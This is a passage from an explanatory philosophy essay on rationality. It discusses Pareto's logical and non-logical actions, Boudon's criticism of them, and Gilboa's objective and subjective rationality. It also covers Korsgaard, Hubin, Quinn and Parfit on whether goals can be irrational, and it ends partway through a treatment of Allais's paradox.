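When an action has a real result that the agent did not intend, Pareto also asked whether the agent would accept that result if he knew about it. He applied this to two rulers who saw themselves as men of destiny. William I of Prussia wanted to make his country great, and Pareto thought he would have accepted what his policies really achieved. Napoleon III wanted to make mankind happy, and Pareto thought he would have rejected what his policies achieved. Pareto simply asserted both verdicts, but the distinction is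 useful because it separates people whose actions serve them well for reasons they don't understand from people whose actions work against their own goals.

### Augurs and employers

In Rome an augur, a priest who read signs in the sky, could postpone a public assembly. Late in the Republic, people no longer believed in the signs, and an augur who postponed an assembly wanted a delay and knew how to get one. Pareto therefore regarded his action as logical. Earlier augurs believed that the gods were helping them to prevent a decision that would harm Rome. Their postponements actually served as a check on hasty decisions, which Pareto compared to the modern requirement that a bill pass several readings or two chambers. The augurs would have welcomed this result, but they did not understand their action that way, so Pareto called it non-logical.

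A spectator would have seen the same announcement and postponement in both periods, so he could not have classified the action without knowing what the augur believed.

In Pareto's example from economics, whether an action is logical depends on whether the market is competitive. Under free competition, a business owner reduces his costs in the hope of increasing his profit. His rivals reduce theirs too, competition brings prices down to the new level of costs, and the gain goes to consumers. The owner would not have chosen this result, so Pareto called his action non-logical. If the owner has a monopoly, no rival forces him to lower his price, so he keeps the gain and the same action is logical. The English translation gives wage-cutting as an example of reducing costs, but the French edition of 1917 does not.

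Pareto's example is less clear-cut than he suggested, because whether the wage cut is logical depends on which of the employer's goals the observer uses. Pareto said that he was considering only immediate goals, and the immediate goal of a wage cut is presumably a smaller wage bill, which the employer gets with or without competitors. An employer might also foresee everything Pareto described and cut wages anyway, because his rivals would otherwise undersell him. His goal would then be to stay in business, and the cut could achieve it.

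### Whose knowledge counts

Pareto admitted that the word "objective" is too strong. All human knowledge is subjective, he wrote, and the two sides of an action differ only because the person classifying it knows more of the facts than the person acting, or thinks he does. If people discovered that sacrifices to Poseidon do help ships, they would have to put the sacrifices in the same class as rowing. Pareto considered this obvious, since people can classify things only by using the knowledge they have.

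An action's classification can therefore change long after the agent has died. Mises's cancer doctors acted logically according to the best-informed people of their own time, but non-logically according to their successors. Mises called them rational but badly informed, while Pareto's term "non-logical" makes it harder to tell whether a person chose badly given what was known or acted before better knowledge was available.

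### Goals that nobody can observe

Pareto also required that the objective goal of an action be real, meaning within observation and experience. This requirement does not concern how much anyone knows. He allowed that an agent may have an "imaginary" goal, but such a goal can never count as the objective one.

Suppose two women walk the same road to a shrine, one for exercise and the other for the salvation of her soul. Pareto could call the walk for exercise logical, but not the pilgrim's walk as a means to salvation, however carefully she follows her religion. He could still call each of her steps logical as a means of reaching the shrine.

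A modern sailor could tell the Greek crew that ships arrive just as safely without sacrifices, but nobody can tell the pilgrim anything similar, because nobody has observed what the walk does or fails to do for her soul. Yet Pareto's table has the same "no" for both. He might reply that a scientific classification has to leave out what science cannot observe. That would justify leaving the pilgrim's walk unclassified, but not grouping it with means that have been found useless. Pareto presented the test as a matter of greater knowledge, but his "no" for the pilgrim depends on a judgment about which goals are worth counting.

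The French sociologist Raymond Boudon (2013) points out in *Les actions « logiques » et « non‑logiques » selon Pareto* that Pareto's scheme puts the choice of goals outside logic, since only means can be logical. Instrumentalists would accept something close to this, but they would judge the pilgrim by her own goal and beliefs, whether or not anyone can observe salvation.

### Boudon's reply

Boudon objects that an observer cannot show an agent to be irrational by relying on knowledge the agent lacks. People may have good grounds for thinking that a means will work at one time but not another, or in one society but not another. Pareto appealed to the judgment of those who know more, but others may later know more than they do.

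Boudon takes an example from the sociologist Max Weber. One man makes fire by rubbing sticks together, and another performs a ritual to bring rain. Modern observers consider only the ritual magical because they know that motion can turn into heat. Neither man has learned any physics, so the sparks are as mysterious to the fire-maker as the rain is to the rain-maker. If Pareto were right, we would have to explain the fire-making by the fire-maker's reasons and the ritual by hidden "sentiments", although both men think they have good reasons.

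According to Boudon, Pareto wrongly inferred from the falsity of a belief that the believer had no reasons for it. The chemist Joseph Priestley had reasons for believing in phlogiston, a substance that burning things were thought to release, and no historian explains his mistake by mysterious feelings. Medieval physicists wondered why a boat keeps gliding after the crew has lowered the sails. They assumed that all motion needs a force, so they proposed whirls around the moving body. They were wrong, but they were trying to reconcile a plausible principle with what they saw.

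The comparison of the two men is weakened by a difference in their evidence, which they can see even without knowing physics. The fire-maker usually sees sparks soon after he starts rubbing, while the rain-maker must often wait in vain. Boudon answers with Émile Durkheim's observation that people try to save a theory by adding assumptions before they give it up. A rain-maker may conclude that he made a mistake in the ritual. Scientists also protect theories in this way, often sensibly, and Durkheim saw no reason to expect the rain-maker to be stricter than they are. So a few failures need not make the belief irrational, though this argument is less convincing after a great many.

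Another way to defend the rain-maker is to deny that he is trying to bring rain. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that such rituals express a wish. If so, the observer has mistaken the man's goal, and the ritual does not fail when no rain comes. Boudon rejects this because it conflicts with what people have told anthropologists. Robin Horton reported that Africans he asked said plainly that their rituals were indispensable to farming.

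Boudon does not conclude that all beliefs are equally good. The rain-maker's beliefs can be reasonable in his situation and still be wrong about rain. A person can also be sincere but unreasonable in his situation, like the graduate student who takes his failed exams as proof of his professors' stupidity despite plenty of available evidence to the contrary.

Part of the dispute is about words. Boudon proposes to translate Pareto's "logical" as "rational", but Pareto had already said that a non-logical action need not be illogical, and he marks the sailors' sacrifice "yes" on the subjective side of his table. *Pareto, Mill and the cognitive explanation of collective beliefs* (Bouvier, 2011) recasts the distinction as one between subjective and objective rationality, so the sailors can be subjectively rational without being objectively rational.

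The disagreement about causes is more substantial. Pareto thought that the same underlying feeling leads a man who abhors murder both to refrain from it and to say that the gods punish murderers. But he thought that beliefs can also affect what people do. In a numerical example, a force of 10 pushes a man towards an act. His repugnance has a strength of 4 and his fear of the gods 7, which together are enough to stop him. If his repugnance falls to 2, the total is 9 and he acts. Without the fear of the gods, he would have acted in both cases.

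This leaves open Boudon's question about where the belief in divine punishment comes from, but it supports Bouvier, who argues against reading Pareto as a theorist of feeling alone and finds both emotional and cognitive explanations of belief in his sociology.

### Convincing others

Economists have since replaced Pareto's better-informed observer with an audience that the agent has to convince. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) call a choice objectively rational if the agent can convince others that she is right to make it, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that she is wrong. The economist Herbert Simon's 1947 use of the same terms is closer to Pareto's because, according to Gilboa and colleagues, he used "objective" to mean the experimenter's judgment.

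Gilboa and colleagues compare convincing someone to giving a proof. The agent may start from accepted facts and her own preferences, and use logic, statistics and the axioms of decision theory. If she can prove that the train is at least as good as the bus, and the bus at least as good as walking, she can combine the proofs to show that the train is at least as good as walking. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that "intersubjective" would be more precise than "objective", because they do not appeal to any truth beyond what people accept.

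In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa (2014) treats a judgment as objective when people can expect others to agree with it. In his example, two people both guess that a room is ten metres wide. Their agreement may be a coincidence, so it would be only a weak kind of objectivity. If there is also a measuring tape on the floor, they can expect ten strangers to give the same answer. Gilboa accepts that objectivity in this sense comes in degrees and depends on the culture.

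The new definition can reverse Pareto's verdict. In a port where everyone believed in Poseidon, a sailor could have convinced any reasonable neighbour that a sacrifice before a voyage was wise. The sacrifice would then have been objectively rational in that society, though Pareto would still have called it non-logical. The definition also deals better with the pilgrim. She may be unable to convince a general audience that her walk will save her soul, and the audience may be equally unable to convince her otherwise. Her choice is then subjectively but not objectively rational, a possibility that Pareto's "yes" and "no" did not allow.

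### A bet on rain

The model concerns situations in which the evidence does not settle on a single probability. Let C be the set of probabilities that the evidence allows, and let EUₚ(f) be the expected utility of an act f if the probability is p. Gilboa and colleagues show that certain axioms lead to two rules:

- Unanimity: f is objectively at least as good as g if and only if EUₚ(f) ≥ EUₚ(g) for every p in C.
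- Worst case: f is subjectively at least as good as g if and only if the lowest value of EUₚ(f) is at least as high as the lowest value of EUₚ(g), taking the lowest over all p in C.

Suppose that the chance of rain tomorrow lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and that a bet pays 100 units of utility if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. The bet is worth 100p, so its value lies between 30 and 70. The agent can have the bet or a sure amount:

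| Sure amount | What she can prove | What she chooses under the worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | The bet is better | The bet |
| 40 | Nothing | The sure 40 |
| 75 | The sure amount is better | The sure 75 |

The bet is better than a sure 25 whatever the chance of rain. It is worse than a sure 40 if the chance is 0.3 and better if the chance is 0.7, so she cannot convince others of either choice. She still has to choose, and if she follows the worst-case rule, she treats the bet as worth 30 and takes the 40.

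The two rules give up different von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Unanimity gives up completeness, since it leaves the bet and the sure 40 unranked. The worst-case rule ranks everything but violates independence, which requires that replacing one bet in a mixture with another the agent considers equally good make no difference to the mixture's value. Suppose a second bet pays 100 if it stays dry. Each bet is worth 30 at worst, so the agent is indifferent between them. If a fair coin decides which of the two she holds, she has an even chance of 100 whatever the weather, so this mixture is worth a sure 50. Mixing the rain bet with itself leaves it worth 30.

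Gilboa and colleagues think she need not be ashamed of this violation. She called the two bets equal only because she knew nothing that favoured either, and the mixture protects her against her ignorance. When C contains a single probability, both rules reduce to ordinary expected utility and no longer conflict.

### What the audience has already granted

Both rules use the agent's own utility function. When the agent argues that the bet beats a sure 25, her audience has to accept her valuation of the prizes. Gilboa says explicitly that the person to be convinced adopts the decision maker's goals. In his example, if someone's only goal is to live as long as possible, a reasonable person could convince her not to smoke. In 2014, he thought the evidence about mobile phones was too weak to convince her either way, so using one and avoiding one were both subjectively rational. He does not claim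 to have an argument against a smoker who cares more about smoking than about a long life.

A person's ability to prove that an action is best therefore depends on her goals as well as the evidence. Suppose the singer and the accountant with throat cancer learn only that survival after surgery lies between 0.6 and 0.9, while survival after radiation is still 0.4. For the accountant, with v = 0.9, surgery is worth between 0.54 and 0.81, which is always more than radiation's 0.40. She can convince anyone who accepts her values that surgery is better. For the singer, with v = 0.5, surgery is worth between 0.30 and 0.45, so she cannot prove that either treatment is better. Under the worst-case rule, she chooses radiation.

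The rule behind this last choice rests on an assumption that Gilboa and colleagues call Caution. It requires the agent to consider an option without the uncertainty at least as good as an uncertain one, unless she can prove that the uncertain one is at least as good. Another assumption, Consistency, requires only that she accept whatever she can prove. Gilboa and colleagues regard Consistency as essential to their interpretation but describe Caution as "a much more demanding assumption", and note that many people consider it unreasonable to judge an act by its worst case. For example, if the chance of rain could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99, a cautious agent would prefer a sure 2 to a bet that might well be worth 50.

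Without Caution, she may use a smaller set of probabilities for her own choices than for her proofs. Someone who privately narrows the chance of rain to between 0.45 and 0.55 considers the bet worth at least 45 and refuses the sure 40. Someone who settles on 0.5 considers it worth 50 and also refuses. The evidence does not contradict either of them or the cautious agent. All three can have the same utilities, hear the same forecast and still not be persuaded by one another's arguments. Even the set C is partly a matter of judgment, since people have to decide what counts as hard evidence, just as statisticians have to choose a significance level.

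A single person may use both standards. Gilboa imagines serving on a jury that tries a man for murdering his girlfriend. He distrusts the man but votes to acquit because the evidence leaves reasonable doubt. At home he finds his daughter getting ready for a date with the same man and forbids it. In court he relied on what he could justify to others, but at home he may act on a hunch without proving it to anyone.

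### Irrationality as embarrassment

Gilboa largely leaves the agent to decide which arguments ought to move her. Under a definition he had developed earlier, partly with David Schmeidler, behaviour is irrational for a person if she feels uneasy or embarrassed when shown an analysis of her choices. The analysis may not use new facts or reasoning that she could not have carried out at the time, so the test excludes advice from someone better informed. The petrol drinker would regret her drink on learning what was in the bottle, but that would not make her irrational.

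Gilboa illustrates the test with framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are described in different words. He reports that many of his students have done this in class and that none tried to defend their choices. He therefore conjectures that framing effects are irrational for most people. Failing to play chess perfectly is different, because learning the relevant theorem neither improves a player's game nor gives her reason to be embarrassed when she loses. Ernst Zermelo's theorem of 1913 implies that, if the rules make the game finite, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Nobody knows which is true, and there is no practical way to calculate it.

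Gilboa concedes several weaknesses. Watching what people choose is no longer enough, because one also has to know how they feel about it, and they may hide or exaggerate their embarrassment. Decision theorists can also no longer prove which axioms rationality requires. One person may be ashamed of having intransitive preferences and another may not, and their reactions may vary with education, culture and what is at stake. The oddest consequence is that if two people violate the same axiom and only the more intelligent one understands what is wrong, she is embarrassed and counts as irrational, while the other counts as rational because he doesn't understand the problem.

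He argues that the definition is useful. If people are embarrassed to have violated an axiom, teaching it to them may help them choose better by their own standards. If they aren't embarrassed, teaching will probably change little, and economists should revise their descriptions of how people behave. His classroom observations are weak evidence, since students may keep quiet even when they don't agree with their professor. Experiments in which people review their own choices test this more directly.

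Gilboa's definition also makes rationality depend on goals in another way. A miser who looks through his accounts may find that every decision served his wish to accumulate money, and feel ashamed of that wish. He would then count as irrational, although he made no mistake in how he pursued his goal and nobody else criticised it.

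## The view that some goals are contrary to reason

By Gilboa's definition, a miser is irrational if he is ashamed of his greed but not if he is proud of it. Many philosophers disagree, holding that whether hoarding is a sensible thing to live for depends on what the hoard is good for, not on how he feels about it. Theories of this kind are value-based, meaning that they derive a person's reasons from what is worth achieving or respecting, whether or not she wants it. Desire-based theories derive her reasons from what she wants.

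A value-based theorist can accept most of what instrumentalists say about means. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she can even agree that every reason for action is a reason to bring something about, and deny only that wanting something makes it worth bringing about. Other value-based theorists think that some actions honour what is valuable without producing anything. Tending a friend's grave may be an example.

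A goal is contrary to reason in a weaker sense if a person has no good reason to pursue it, and in a stronger sense if she is irrational for having it. A fanatic who sincerely believes that his cause is worth killing for is wrong about his reasons, but he may still be following his own judgment. Some value-based theorists therefore call his goal unjustified and keep the word "irrational" for people who go against their own judgment.

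Philosophers have given three independent arguments that goals can be contrary to reason. The first starts from the rule about means that even instrumentalists accept, the second from the question of what makes a desire understandable, and the third from an imaginary man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays.

### From a rule about means to a rule about goals

Korsgaard's 1997 paper, *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that nobody can accept the rule to take the means to one's goals and stop there. The main steps are roughly these:

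1. A rule can guide a person only if she is able to break it.
2. She can break the rule about means only if her goals can differ from what she actually does.
3. When they differ, the rule requires her to follow her goal and resist whatever is drawing her away from it.
4. The rule can require this only if she has some reason to keep pursuing the goal.
5. The rule about means does not supply that reason, because it is silent about which goals to have.
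6. Anyone bound by the rule about means must therefore also be bound by some principle about goals.

Broome's man sits singing on the windowsill of a burning hotel. If his goal were whatever he was doing, it would be to sing, and he would be achieving it. To call him irrational, we have to say that his intention to live has a claim on him that his wish to sing does not. Korsgaard thinks an instrumentalist could try to say this in two ways. One is to say that the man has reason to want to live, which is already a judgment about a goal. The other is to say that the man "really" wants to live. The instrumentalist would then have to explain why people ought to do what they really want when something else tempts them, and Korsgaard regards this as a further principle that goes beyond means.

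In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) is suspicious of the word "really" in the claim that an addict does not really want heroin. Someone who mistakes white vinegar for vodka does not really want what is in her glass, and she will put it down when a friend tells her what it is. But an addict may know exactly what heroin is and what it will do to him, and still want it. Korsgaard suggests that people who say he does not really want it have already decided that wanting heroin is irrational, and are presenting that verdict as a fact about his psychology.

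In that lecture she argues against the belief, common among economists, that the rule about means already requires people to seek the greatest total satisfaction of their desires. She replies that the greatest total is a particular goal, and that reaching it may require a person to sacrifice something she wants very much. A woman who would give up everything else for one great love affair needs a reason to prefer the total, and a rule about means does not provide one. An instrumentalist can accept this conclusion if, like Hume, he is willing to stop calling imprudence irrational, but many people who think they judge only means would not be willing to do that.

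### Requiring coherence without approving of the goal

Step 4 is the obvious place to resist Korsgaard's argument. On the wide-scope reading, the man on the windowsill could also become coherent by giving up his intention to live, so a critic can call him incoherent without approving of any of his goals. Kant noticed that a doctor and a poisoner can fail in the same way, by not intending what each believes is necessary to heal or to kill. The poisoner can plainly be incoherent in this way, so the requirement to take the means to one's goals does not apply only to people with good goals.

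This reply makes the requirement of coherence easy to satisfy, because a person can drop any goal that becomes inconvenient. Suppose a student plans to become a doctor, gives up when the first examination approaches, plans to become an engineer instead, and gives that up too. She is never incoherent, but she never achieves anything either. Korsgaard holds that someone who is always "derailed by timidity, idleness, or depression" never really adopts a goal, and is therefore a succession of desires rather than an agent. If Korsgaard is right, everyone who acts has a reason to persist in their goals.

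The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that one lapse does not threaten anyone's status as an agent, so this argument cannot explain why a single failure to take the means to a goal is irrational. The argument also gives little support for condemning particular goals, because a persistent poisoner is as much an agent as a persistent doctor.

Korsgaard has another explanation, which does cover single cases. She thinks that adopting a goal means giving oneself a law, so a person who then neglects the means fails to live up to her own commitment. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, agrees that people have a capacity for choice that beliefs and desires alone do not explain. But he objects that people can adopt a goal without seeing anything good in it. A man may set out to humiliate his former wife while admitting that there is no good reason to. He can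 still pursue this goal competently or incompetently, so the rule about means applies to him even if he does not endorse the goal.

Instrumentalists also have to say where reasons come from if goals do not need reasons behind them. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, sets out the difficulty as three claims:

- Practical reason endorses only what serves an agent's goals.
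- A goal cannot pass on reasons to the means unless there is a reason for the goal.
- Nobody can assess an ultimate goal, taken by itself, as rational or irrational.

If a goal must have a reason behind it, and ultimate goals have none, then practical reason never endorses anything. Hubin rejects the first claim, and defends his view by a comparison with law. A statute is valid if a legislature passed it in accordance with more basic rules. H. L. A. Hart argued that the most basic rule of a legal system is neither valid nor invalid, because people use it to decide which other rules are valid. He compared it to the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre, whose own length could not sensibly be called correct or incorrect. Hubin thinks the same is true of ultimate goals. They are facts about a person's psychology, and calling an action rationally advisable for that person just means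 that it is suitably related to those facts.

Hubin admits that such a verdict carries less weight than many people want. He would urge anyone whose fundamental values were those of the Nazi Party to act against the reasons those values gave them. So he and Korsgaard could want the same person to do the same thing, but disagree about whether that person had a reason to do it. Step 4 in Korsgaard's argument is convincing if "she has a reason" means that something really counts in favour of her action. It is much less convincing if the phrase means only that the action fits what she values. Hubin's comparison shows that the second meaning is consistent, but not that it is the one people care about when they decide what to do.

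Hubin can also criticise more than his opponents expect. He imagines Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother for its own sake. She can't have one, but as long as she wants it, she keeps putting time and effort into it at the expense of her other goals. An instrumentalist can advise her to try to stop wanting it, even though it is an ultimate goal, because it interferes with her other goals. He couldn't make a similar argument to a cruel man whose cruelty didn't interfere with anything he cared about.

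Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, argues that instrumentalists already accept an unconditional requirement. The instruction to exercise applies only to people who have a goal that exercise serves, such as health, but the instruction to take the means to one's goals applies to every rational being, whatever her goals are. An instrumentalist who accepts this second instruction cannot reject moral requirements merely because they too are supposed to apply to everyone. Korsgaard thinks that this instruction and Kant's moral principle, that we should act only on principles we could will as laws for everyone, both belong to the nature of action itself.

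The philosopher Thomas Hill argued that the rule about means is conditional, since nobody can derive an instruction from it without knowing someone's goals. Even if Korsgaard is right that the rule is unconditional, Kant's principle needs its own defence. An instrumentalist can agree that reason requires everyone to be coherent but deny that it requires anything else. Philippa Foot pointed out that the rules of etiquette also apply to people who do not care about them, and that such people may still have no reason to obey.

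Korsgaard's argument weakens the idea that instrumentalism is the cautious position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not clear that "you ought to take the means" is any easier to fit into a scientific picture of the world than "you ought to help a drowning man". But Korsgaard's conclusion is only that some goals must be required if any means are, and someone who accepts it still has to work out which goals those are.

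### The saucer of mud and the radio

A different argument starts with desires that seem to have no point. In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for anything. People will probably guess that he enjoys the smell, that the mud is a symbol of something, or that he wants one thing of his own. If he rejects every suggestion, they will begin to doubt that he wants the mud at all. Anscombe concluded that a person who wants something must see some good in it.

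Her condition is easy to meet. She thought that even Satan met it when he made evil his good, because he could prize the freedom of a will that submits to nobody. A wicked goal can therefore be perfectly intelligible. On her account, the person only has to see something good in his goal, and he may be mistaken. To get from her condition to a value-based theory, one has to add that his reasons depend on whether he is right.

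The philosopher Warren Quinn came closer to that conclusion. He imagined being in a state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off, though not in order to hear music or the news. Quinn, as quoted by Hubin, could not see that this "bizarre functional state" gave him even a prima facie reason to turn on a radio, meaning a reason that counts unless others outweigh it. He specified that turning on the radio would have no drawbacks. Otherwise someone could say he had a small reason that was outweighed by the trouble of crossing the room.

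The example challenges the view, held by many philosophers, that a desire is a state that disposes a person to act in certain ways. If a desire is only such a disposition, and desires give people reasons, then the man in Quinn's example has a reason to turn on radios. If he has no such reason, either a desire must be more than a disposition or desires do not provide reasons by themselves.

A bare disposition seems to justify nothing because it explains only why a person moves. Hubin agrees, noting that some people are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings or to become tongue-tied when they meet a celebrity, and nobody concludes that they value doing so. But he says he knows of no instrumentalist who thinks a disposition is enough. On his view, justification depends on a person valuing something for its own sake.

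We can add to the example until the man clearly does value having radios on. He might feel pleased when he turns one on and regret the ones he has missed. Hubin suspects that Quinn would still have seen no reason for the man to turn radios on, and that Quinn's worry was therefore the same as Korsgaard's, about how reasons arise in the first place.

These additions also make the example less useful to either side. If turning on radios delights the man, a value-based theorist can agree that he has a reason to do it, since delight is worth having. To separate the theories, we need someone who cares deeply that radios should be on but gets no pleasure, relief or interest from it. Such a person is hard to imagine, and it is hard to be confident about what he has reason to do. A stamp collector may come fairly close. His years of searching for the last stamp in a series can seem pointless to outsiders,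 but he would probably say that a complete set is a fine thing to have, which would meet Anscombe's condition.

The example leaves desire-based theorists with the harder question of what valuing is. If valuing something means believing that it is good, then it seems to matter whether the belief is true, and the theory has become value-based. If valuing is a feeling or a habit of attention without such a belief, a critic can ask why it gives anyone a reason to act, as Quinn asked about the disposition. Hubin answers that no further justification is needed, because valuing is what having a reason consists in. Quinn's example helps Hubin's critics explain their dissatisfaction, but it does not refute him.

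According to Raz, having a goal seems to provide a reason, even if it does not, because people generally believe that their goals are worth pursuing and so believe that they have reason to take the means. If they are mistaken, he thinks, it is only about what the reason is. The singer has reason to look after her voice because singing is worthwhile, and she may express this by saying that she wants to sing.

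### Pain on future Tuesdays

The most famous example of a goal that seems irrational in itself comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984, section 46). Parfit described a man who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. He is indifferent to pain and pleasure on any future Tuesday, although during each Tuesday he minds pain as much as anyone else. He would therefore choose a very painful operation on a future Tuesday over a much milder one the next day.

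Parfit designed the case so that the man makes no factual error. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will mind it when it comes, and he agrees that he will be the one who suffers. He has no superstition about Tuesdays and knows that the days of the week are a convention. Parfit said that the man's pattern of concern was still irrational, because the fact that an agony will occur on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

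Suppose the operation would cause 100 units of pain on Tuesday or 10 on Wednesday. On Sunday the man gives Tuesday's pain no weight, so he compares 0 with 10 and books the operation for Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he compares 100 with 10 and wishes he had booked Wednesday. He could have predicted this regret on Sunday, but he would still have booked Tuesday.

Hume would have found no error in the man's beliefs. An instrumentalist who considers only the man's desires on Sunday will also find that he chose the right means to satisfy them. A desire-based theorist can object to the choice by counting the man's later desires too, since on Tuesday he will desperately want the pain to stop. But the theorist then has to explain why people should care now about desires they don't yet have. If the theorist answers that everyone ought to care about their own future, the theorist seems to be judging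 goals.

Sharon Street replied to Parfit in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values, given the facts. She discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose values are bizarre but perfectly consistent, and argues that philosophers call such people irrational too quickly because they have not imagined the cases in enough detail. She thinks that once we describe such a creature fully and remove its inconsistencies, it will seem very alien to us, and the charge of irrationality will be much less convincing.

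*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post written in reply, discusses Street's point about a man whose preferences change at midnight. His earlier and later selves would work against each other. On Monday he might hide his car keys so that he couldn't escape from the hospital, and on Tuesday he would search for them. Such a man seems irrational, but an instrumentalist who requires coherence over time can agree and attribute the irrationality to his conflict with himself. The example would then not show that anything was wrong with his goal.

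We can remove the conflict by supposing that his indifference lasts through Tuesday itself, so that he feels the surgeon's knife and does not mind it. But a sensation that a person doesn't mind at all is hardly suffering, so he is no longer indifferent to agony. Choosing that sensation over a pain he would hate on Wednesday is sensible, and Parfit could agree, because the man no longer does what Parfit found irrational.

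The blog post argues that the example can be understood in a third way. For a proper test, the man must be both in agony and coherent. Suppose that on Tuesday he suffers terribly and screams for it to stop, yet stands by his decision, would not cancel the operation if he could, and makes the same choice the next time. Unlike a martyr, he doesn't think his pain serves a purpose, and he accepts it only because it is Tuesday. Parfit's supporters will say that he fails to respond to a strong reason to avoid the agony, while Street's supporters will say that he has violated no standard he accepts.

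### What the intuitions can prove

Most people who hear Parfit's example feel sure that the man is irrational. They may feel sure partly because they imagine the man in the original story, who will bitterly regret his choice, and partly because they can't believe that anyone could look back on his own agony and approve. Neither reason would be evidence against a goal that a coherent person could hold.

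Street has also argued that evolution would have given us this conviction whether or not it was true. Animals that ignored injuries one day in seven would have left fewer descendants, so we should expect to find such indifference absurd. But evolution may equally explain why we dislike inconsistency. If an evolutionary explanation discredits our belief that agony matters on every day of the week, it would seem to discredit our belief in coherence too.

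Street's own intuition is no more decisive, because a coherent eccentric who isn't confused might still be overlooking something. Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, modelled on the Roman emperor, whose aim is to make other people suffer. Greater consistency does not improve Caligula's goal, and many people would say that it makes him worse. Street can answer that they are objecting to his cruelty, not his reasoning. She can't give the same answer about the man in Parfit's example, who harms nobody else, which is partly why the example has lasted.

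The intuition against the Tuesday man is good evidence about the standards most people apply to their own lives. They think a person should care about his future suffering whenever it will occur, and they do not regard this as merely their own preference. The intuition is much weaker evidence that the same standard applies to a creature who doesn't share it, since Street denies exactly this.

The intuition also applies to more cases than it first seems to. A man who won't save for retirement because he cares only about this year's pleasures draws his line at the end of December instead of around Tuesdays. His attitude is more familiar, and he has some excuse because he may not live to enjoy his savings. But if the Tuesday man is irrational because his line is arbitrary, it is hard to deny that the man who won't save is irrational too.

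### When people with different goals are both right

A value-based theory does not imply that everyone should have the same goals. Raz writes that he might spend next spring on a Greek island, in the American Southwest, or at home catching up on his writing. He has a good enough reason for each, and he should not do more than one. He would not be making a mistake whichever he chose, and neither would two friends who chose differently from each other.

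The case of the singer and the accountant with throat cancer is similar. A natural voice and a better chance of survival are both valuable, so a value-based theorist can hold that both women chose well without deciding that either good is greater. The theorist can add that a voice is worth more to someone who has trained it for twenty years and loves to use it. In ordinary cases like this, the two kinds of theory usually lead to the same verdict, but for different reasons.

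Another patient might also put life without her voice at 0.5, but only because she most enjoys making threatening phone calls to strangers. Her calculation is the same as the singer's, so an instrumentalist must say that radiation is the logical choice for both women. A value-based theorist can accept the arithmetic but deny that this patient has the singer's reason to keep her voice, because frightening strangers is not worth doing, however much she enjoys it. She may have other reasons to want a voice, but she did not base the 0.5 on them.

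Value-based theorists disagree about many goals that fall between the singer's and the caller's. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on well-kept lawns, and who earns his living by solving hard mathematical problems. Rawls accepted that counting grass was what was good for this man, if that really was his nature. Theorists who think enjoyment is valuable whatever its object will agree that he has good reason to count, while those who think enjoyment has value only when its object deserves it will say he is wasting his gifts. Those who hold the second view then have to explain what he is missing, and it would not be enough to say that few other people would enjoy counting grass.

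## Whether consistency can be tested without judging goals

Instrumentalists can avoid judging the goal of the man who counts grass and criticise him only if his choices conflict with one another. But to find a conflict, a critic must first decide which outcomes count as the same and what rule his choices should follow. Some philosophers and economists think she can't decide these things without judging what he cares about.

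### Allais's two choices

At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Allais put some imaginary gambles to the American statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility theory. In the best-known version, a person makes two separate choices. The first is between A and B, and the second is between C and D:

- A: 1 million for certain.
- B: a 0.89 chance of 1 million, a 0.10 chance of 5 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing.
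- C: a 0.11 chance of 1 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 0.10 chance of 5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. They don't want to risk a certain million, but in the second choice they will probably win nothing anyway, so they accept a slightly smaller chance of a much bigger prize.

No one who maximises expected utility over amounts of money can prefer both A and D. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million. Preferring A to B means that

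u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. An instrumentalist seems to have found the kind of fault she wanted, one she can point out to both misers and spendthrifts.

Savage made the conflict easier to see by imagining a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

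| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | Nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | 5 million | Nothing |

A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If we cover the last column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. The independence axiom implies that tickets that pay the same either way should not affect the choice, so anyone who takes A should also take C.

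### Two kinds of nothing

A person who chose A and D might reply that the table leaves out how much she would mind getting nothing. If she draws ticket 1, she gets nothing under both B and D, but she would mind it much more under B, because she could have had a certain million. Under D, she was always likely to get nothing.

Suppose she assigns 0 to ordinary nothing, 1 to a million, 1.2 to 5 million, and −2 to "nothing, when I could have had a certain million". Then:

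- A is worth 1.
- B is worth 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.99.
- C is worth 0.11 × 1 = 0.11.
- D is worth 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12.

She now maximises expected utility by choosing A and D. Her choices are the same as before, and only the critic's list of outcomes has changed.

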